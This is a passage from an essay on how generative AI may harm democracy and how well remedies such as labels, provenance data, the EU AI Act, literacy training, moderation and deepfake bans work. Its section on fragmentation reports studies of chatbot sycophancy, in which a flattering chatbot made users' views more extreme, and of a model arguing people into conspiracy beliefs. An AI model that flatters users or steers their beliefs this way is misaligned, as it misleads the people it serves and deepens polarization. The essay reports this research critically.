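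News use is only one part of political life, and none of these experiments measured voting. Turnout in Slovakia rose from 65.8 percent in 2020 to 68.5 percent in 2023, the year of the Šimečka recording, while first-round turnout in Argentina fell by about three points between 2019 and 2023. Too many other things changed between those elections to attribute either shift to AI. In the petition experiments described earlier, people who talked with an AI became more likely to sign, which is some evidence against apathy, but that AI was urging them to take part.

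There is even less evidence that AI entertainment and companions crowd out civic activity. SAUFEX, a European project on resistance to disinformation, argues that AI's effects on people's resilience could harm democratic life, and calls for more research. The work it cites includes a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues (2025), in which people who used a chatbot more each day also reported more loneliness and less socializing with other people. However, lonely people may just be more likely to use chatbots, and people who socialize less can still vote.

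A better test would be to pay a random group of heavy users to give up AI entertainment for a month or two before an election, then check official records to see whether they voted at a higher rate than a comparison group. The test would need many participants, because a change in turnout of one or two percentage points is hard to detect. If the group that gave up AI entertainment did not vote at a higher rate, that would count against the entertainment explanation.

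### One public or many

People can also lose their shared reality without leaving politics, if each of them receives a different account of events. Social media feeds already select posts based on what a user has watched or liked. A chatbot could take this further, because it usually gives one answer instead of a page of competing links, as a search engine does, and it may remember what the user has told it before. *Lawful but Awful* (2025) describes how chatbots that learn people's preferences and prejudices might reinforce them. Part of the risk is *sycophancy*, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear.

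Suppose two neighbours ask their chatbots whether the police overreacted at a protest. If the wording of their questions reveals opposing views, and each neighbour gets an agreeable answer, they may end up further apart while both believe they have looked into the matter. Critics can't point out slant in these answers as they can in a newspaper, because the conversations are private.

Research on social media gives some reason to doubt that most people will end up isolated in this way. *Echo Chambers and Filter Bubbles Don't Reflect Our Media Environment*, a review from McGill's centre, concludes that very few people receive mainly information that confirms their beliefs. It also warns that researchers measure the problem inconsistently and often study one platform at a time, although most people use several. Someone with a one-sided feed on one app may still hear the other side on television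 or at work.

Another of the centre's reviews, *The Role of Social Media in Polarizing Canadians*, estimates that roughly 5 to 10 percent of people are in echo chambers or strongly polarized by what they see online. This small group can matter a great deal because its members are unusually active. During Canada's 2019 federal election, 10 percent of the population produced about 80 percent of the political content on Twitter, and they disliked the other side much more than the average Canadian did. Small, committed groups also have influence offline, since only 1 or 2 percent of eligible voters decide some party leadership races.

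People who post, protest and vote in elections that most citizens ignore are the opposite of Hiebert's apathetic voters. Their behaviour is evidence of polarization at the edges of society, and it supports his forecast only if their dominance of political discussion drives quieter people away.

Chatbots might not follow the pattern of social media, because even people who never post about politics may ask a chatbot a political question. Rathje and colleagues tested the effects of flattery with 3,285 participants in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025). Brief political conversations with a flattering chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. Participants preferred the flattering chatbot and considered it unbiased. That preference is a concern because companies have a commercial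 reason to build what users enjoy.

Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* presents the opposite possibility, that chatbots could remedy the fragmentation that the internet caused. In the 1960s, about 90 percent of Americans watching the news on a given evening were watching one of three networks. If hundreds of millions of people now ask a handful of models their questions and get broadly similar answers, those models could again give the public a common source of information. A politically slanted model would be a serious problem, but it would push all its users in the same direction, so it would not split the public unless people chose chatbots according to their politics.

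Chatbots can both weaken and strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Science* in 2024 that a short conversation with an AI reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20 percent on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes experiments in which a model argued for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. The model was about as effective at increasing belief as at reducing it. A later corrective conversation reversed the increase, and telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies. Whether chatbots narrow disagreement or deepen it therefore depends heavily on the instructions companies give them, and on whether people keep using a chatbot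 that tells them they are wrong.

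## The remedies and how well they work

The PYMNTS summary of Hiebert's 2024 commentary contains no remedies, though the original may. His argument does imply a demanding test for other people's proposals. If the main harm is that citizens stop believing genuine evidence and give up on politics, a remedy must make them doubt fakes without reducing their trust in what is real.

In its 2025 brief, CIGI, Hiebert's publisher, calls on governments to hold AI companies liable for harms they could reasonably have foreseen, ban the use of AI to impersonate real people or organizations, and require watermarks or other provenance tools. These measures make companies and lawmakers responsible for addressing the problem, which fits Hiebert's argument because he expects voters to tire of working out what is real.

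Liability addresses the first step in Hiebert's argument, the supply of cheap fakes. A company that might have to pay for the damage from a forged speech has a reason to refuse to produce it. Some makers of video tools already require the consent of the person shown, but CIGI points out that others release open-source tools without this limit. Suing those developers would not remove the copies people already have, so liability would probably stop more pranksters than determined propagandists.

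### Labels on AI content

Labels identify content that AI made or altered, so they act on the second link, telling true from false. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) tested several labels on 7,579 Americans. Every label made people less likely to believe the content's claims, but labels that disclosed only the use of AI had little effect on whether people said they would engage with the content.

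Labels also lower belief in true material. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An "AI-generated" label made headlines seem less accurate, even when they were true or a human had written them. The effect was a third the size of the effect of labelling a headline false. It arose because participants assumed that AI had written the whole item without supervision. A party that honestly labels an AI translation of a real speech would therefore lose some credibility, and a forger would avoid that loss by leaving the label off.

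Labels work better when they cover everything. In the 2024 experiment on deepfake labels mentioned earlier, 204 people watched videos of Joe Biden, each correctly marked as real or fake. They later identified about 94 percent of the fakes and 84 percent of the real videos. Labelling on social media is far less complete, and the gaps can mislead people. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found in *The Implied Truth Effect* that putting warnings on some false headlines made those without warnings seem more accurate.

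Labels are more informative when platforms label more of the fakes. Suppose a feed contains 1,000 videos, of which 100 are fake. If the platform labels 4 of the fakes, the rate researchers found for TikTok in the Canadian influencer network, then 96 of the remaining 996 videos are fake, or 9.6 percent, so a viewer learns almost nothing from a missing label. If the platform labels 90, only 10 of the remaining 910 are fake, or about 1 percent. Few campaigns disclosed their AI videos in the 2026 midterms, so voluntary disclosure is unlikely to make up for missing platform labels.

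### Provenance data and the EU's rules

With provenance tools, a camera or editing program records which device or software made a file and what edits followed, then signs the record with a cryptographic key. If someone later changes the file without updating the record, the signature no longer matches. A watermark does a similar job by hiding a signal in the image or sound.

This approach can also help with the third link, because it gives people a way to defend genuine evidence. A politician who wants to exploit the liar's dividend by calling a real recording fake will find that harder if the recording's signed history leads back to a journalist's camera.

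People have to understand the provenance record, however. *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 595 people in the United States and Britain. Provenance information often made participants doubt deceptive images, especially when it showed that an image combined several pictures. But when the record was incomplete or invalid, some participants disbelieved honest images too.

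Provenance records are often incomplete because a screenshot doesn't copy the signed history and platforms often remove it. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video to eight platforms for *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*. Only YouTube told users that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description. If the public came to expect provenance data on everything, a liar could cite its absence to dismiss a real recording. Even a recording with an intact record can have a false caption.

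The European Union now requires both marks and labels. Article 50 of its AI Act obliges companies that offer generative AI to mark the output so that software can detect it. Organizations that use AI to make deepfakes must disclose that they are AI-generated. Satirical and artistic works need only a notice that does not interfere with the audience's enjoyment, and AI-written text on public affairs needs no notice if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes have no duty to disclose it.

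These duties started on August 2, 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May to give companies with generators already on the market until December 2, 2026 to add the machine-readable marks. Companies that breach the duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The marking rule should help with low coverage, the main weakness of voluntary labels, but it is too new for anyone to have measured its effect on voters. It also won't stop a propagandist from running an open-source model and removing the mark.

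### Media literacy training

Training also acts on the second link, by improving voters' judgment. Guess, Lerner and colleagues (2020) tested a short list of Facebook's tips for spotting false news in *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news*. The tips widened the gap between people's accuracy ratings for mainstream and false headlines by 26.5 percent in the United States and by 17.5 percent among educated internet users in India. They had no effect in a largely rural part of northern India. Only the American improvement was still measurable weeks later.

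In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (2024), Hoes, Aitken and colleagues tested literacy tips, fact-checks and news coverage of misinformation in experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three reduced belief in false claims, but they also made people more doubtful of true ones.

That trade can be bad when most of what people see is true. Suppose someone reads 100 news items, five of them false, and training makes them 10 percentage points less likely to believe each false item and 3 points less likely to believe each true one. On average, they will believe 0.5 fewer false items and 2.85 fewer true ones. By Hiebert's standard, such training would do harm, even though it appears to improve people's ability to tell true items from false ones.

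Better training teaches people to check other sources. In a trial described by Wineburg and colleagues in *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2022), six lessons taught some of 499 American high school students to leave an unfamiliar website and see what other sources said about it, as professional fact-checkers do. They became better at judging credibility than students who had ordinary classes. The lessons dealt with websites rather than deepfakes, but the method should carry over, since a voter can check who else is reporting a clip without having to look for flaws in the video.

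The Munich Security Conference's *AI-pocalypse* review listed voter scepticism among the likely reasons AI did little damage in the 2024 elections. It also found that more people were disengaging from political information. Scepticism protects people who go on to check a story, but it can also lead people to stop following the news.

### Moderation by platforms

Platforms can limit how many people see fakes, even though they can't stop people from making them. CIGI argues that platforms have been giving up this capacity as they need it more. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, the company laid off about 80 percent of its staff, including an AI ethics team. Meta disbanded its Responsible AI team and announced in early 2025 that it would replace fact-checking with notes that users write and vote on. David Evan Harris, one of the brief's two authors, used to work on Meta's responsible AI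 and civic integrity teams, so he knows the subject well but may be inclined to value such work highly.

User-written notes have some effect on how widely false posts spread. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) found that reposts on X, formerly Twitter, fell by nearly half once a post had a note. Over the post's whole life, the reduction was only about 12 percent, because most of the sharing happened before the note appeared.

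Ball (2026) reports in *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours* that Britain's Electoral Commission is building an AI system to alert candidates within three hours of a significant deepfake appearing on social media. The commission's chief executive, Vijay Rangarajan, cited a fake video from Ireland's 2025 presidential election in which the candidate Catherine Connolly seemed to withdraw and call off the vote. He said a similar fake in Britain would "move a significant amount of votes". The Irish case only weakly supports that prediction because Connolly won, though the video did urge her supporters to stay home. An early alert would not take such a video down, but it would let a candidate deny the story while people could still vote.

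These remedies are hard to apply to private messages. CIGI wants companies to preserve encryption while acting against accounts that repeatedly break the rules. That might stop a prolific spreader whom other users report, but not a clip that thousands of people each forward once to their relatives.

### Bans on deceptive deepfakes

Canada has banned deceptive deepfakes of political figures. Riehl (2026) reported in *Canada bans “sophisticated deepfakes” of political figures* that Bill C-25, the Strong and Free Elections Act, had received royal assent by June 19, 2026. The act makes it illegal to create or distribute an imitation of a political figure's image or voice that people are likely to mistake for the real person, if the intent is to mislead. It protects candidates, party leaders and the chief electoral officer, among others, and allows parody and satire as a defence. The old law covered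 only people who passed themselves off as someone else, so a person who posted a forged clip of a party leader under their own name could escape it.

Riehl does not say when the ban takes effect. Under the Canada Elections Act, an amendment does not apply to an election called within six months of its passage unless the chief electoral officer announces that preparations are complete. Without that announcement, the ban could not apply to a federal election called before mid-December 2026.

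The act would cover a Canadian version of the Šimečka recording, and its parody defence would protect Milei's lion. It would miss much of what Canadians saw in 2026, because the accounts that drew 22 million views mostly used the faces of influencers, who are not political figures. Prosecutors would also have to identify the operators and prove intent. In *Canadian Policy Responses to Artificial Intelligence–Generated Threats to Democratic Elections*, Chris Tenove, Spencer McKay and Heidi Tworek divide the harmful uses of AI in elections into deception, harassment and pollution of the information system. A ban on imitating politicians addresses deception and some harassment, but Hiebert's argument is mostly about pollution of the information system.

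In the United States, 31 states have passed laws on election deepfakes. Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026), in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, object to laws that single out AI, because a narrow definition of the technology would let a liar produce the same lie with a different tool, while a broad one might outlaw ordinary photo editing. The objection has less force against Canada's act, which also requires an intent to mislead and a likelihood that people will be mistaken. American courts can also strike down such laws on free speech grounds, as a federal judge did in August 2025 with California's ban on deceptive election deepfakes.

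Powers Gardner and Cleland add that election officials now worry more about fake evidence of fraud than about fakes of candidates. Los Angeles County's registrar reported that during California's June 2026 primary, people used AI to alter public footage of ballot counting to support fraud claims. A law against imitating politicians would not cover that footage, which may damage trust in elections more than a forged speech would.

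Taiwan's experience suggests that even a carefully drafted law can go unused. *Taiwan's Election Needs a Deepfake Law That Works* (Lin, 2026) describes the procedure that the legislature created in 2023. A candidate asks the police to examine a suspicious clip. If they confirm that it is a deepfake, the candidate can demand its removal, and the platform has two days to comply. In three years, which included a presidential election, nobody reported an election deepfake this way. Lin blames safeguards that legislators added to protect free speech. The procedure can also be too slow. The Slovak recording appeared two days before the vote, so a platform could have obeyed such a law and still left the clip up until polling day.

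In November 2026, Kuhu Badgi of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reached a similar conclusion about governments worldwide. In *Deepfakes Are Dominating Global Elections, and Regulation Is Playing Catch-Up*, Badgi finds that they struggle to distinguish deception from political expression and to enforce their rules before misleading content reaches voters. Judging expression carefully takes time, which makes early enforcement harder.

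Governments that put speed and control first can do other damage. CIVICUS found that Singapore's tight rules protected its elections but risked restricting free expression. De Nadal and Jančárik warn in *Beyond the deepfake hype* that panic encourages such responses. They note that several governments have made "fake news" a crime, with penalties including prison. Germany did better in the CIVICUS comparison by combining strong regulation with independent fact-checkers, and it kept public trust. But Germany already had strong institutions, so its rules may explain only part of its success.

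### Whether fakes should come first

Dean Jackson and Samuel Woolley think the focus on election fakes is a mistake. In *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy*, they put three slower risks first: that AI will replace political communication and so weaken representative government, that it will concentrate wealth and power until only the façade of democracy remains, and that media economics will leave trustworthy news with even fewer resources. They also want policymakers to rely less on industry views. In *Don't Panic Yet*, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay agree that attention to AI distracts from structural threats, such as laws and practices that keep people from voting.

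The remedies' record gives this view some support. Labels, watermarks and moderation all depend on a few companies, and Twitter's layoffs showed how quickly a new owner can withdraw such protection. Rangarajan also said that the Electoral Commission had detected signs of "algorithmic bias" in at least one British election. No deepfake law would prevent this kind of interference, which, as Ball explains, would probably require a platform's own involvement.

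Defenders of Hiebert's priorities can answer that a forged withdrawal speech needs a response within hours, while rebuilding local news or breaking up concentrated power would take many years. A ban on impersonation requires few resources, and a government can adopt one while also pursuing those slower reforms. The risks Jackson and Woolley describe are also forecasts, no better tested than Hiebert's.

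That is a good reason to keep narrow bans and fast alerts, but not to make them the main effort. Students who learn to check claims elsewhere need reliable sources, and the German readers who returned to their newspaper after failing the AI quiz could do so only because it still existed. If Hiebert is right that the greatest danger is people giving up on finding the truth, funding trustworthy news may do more to prevent it than another law against deepfakes.
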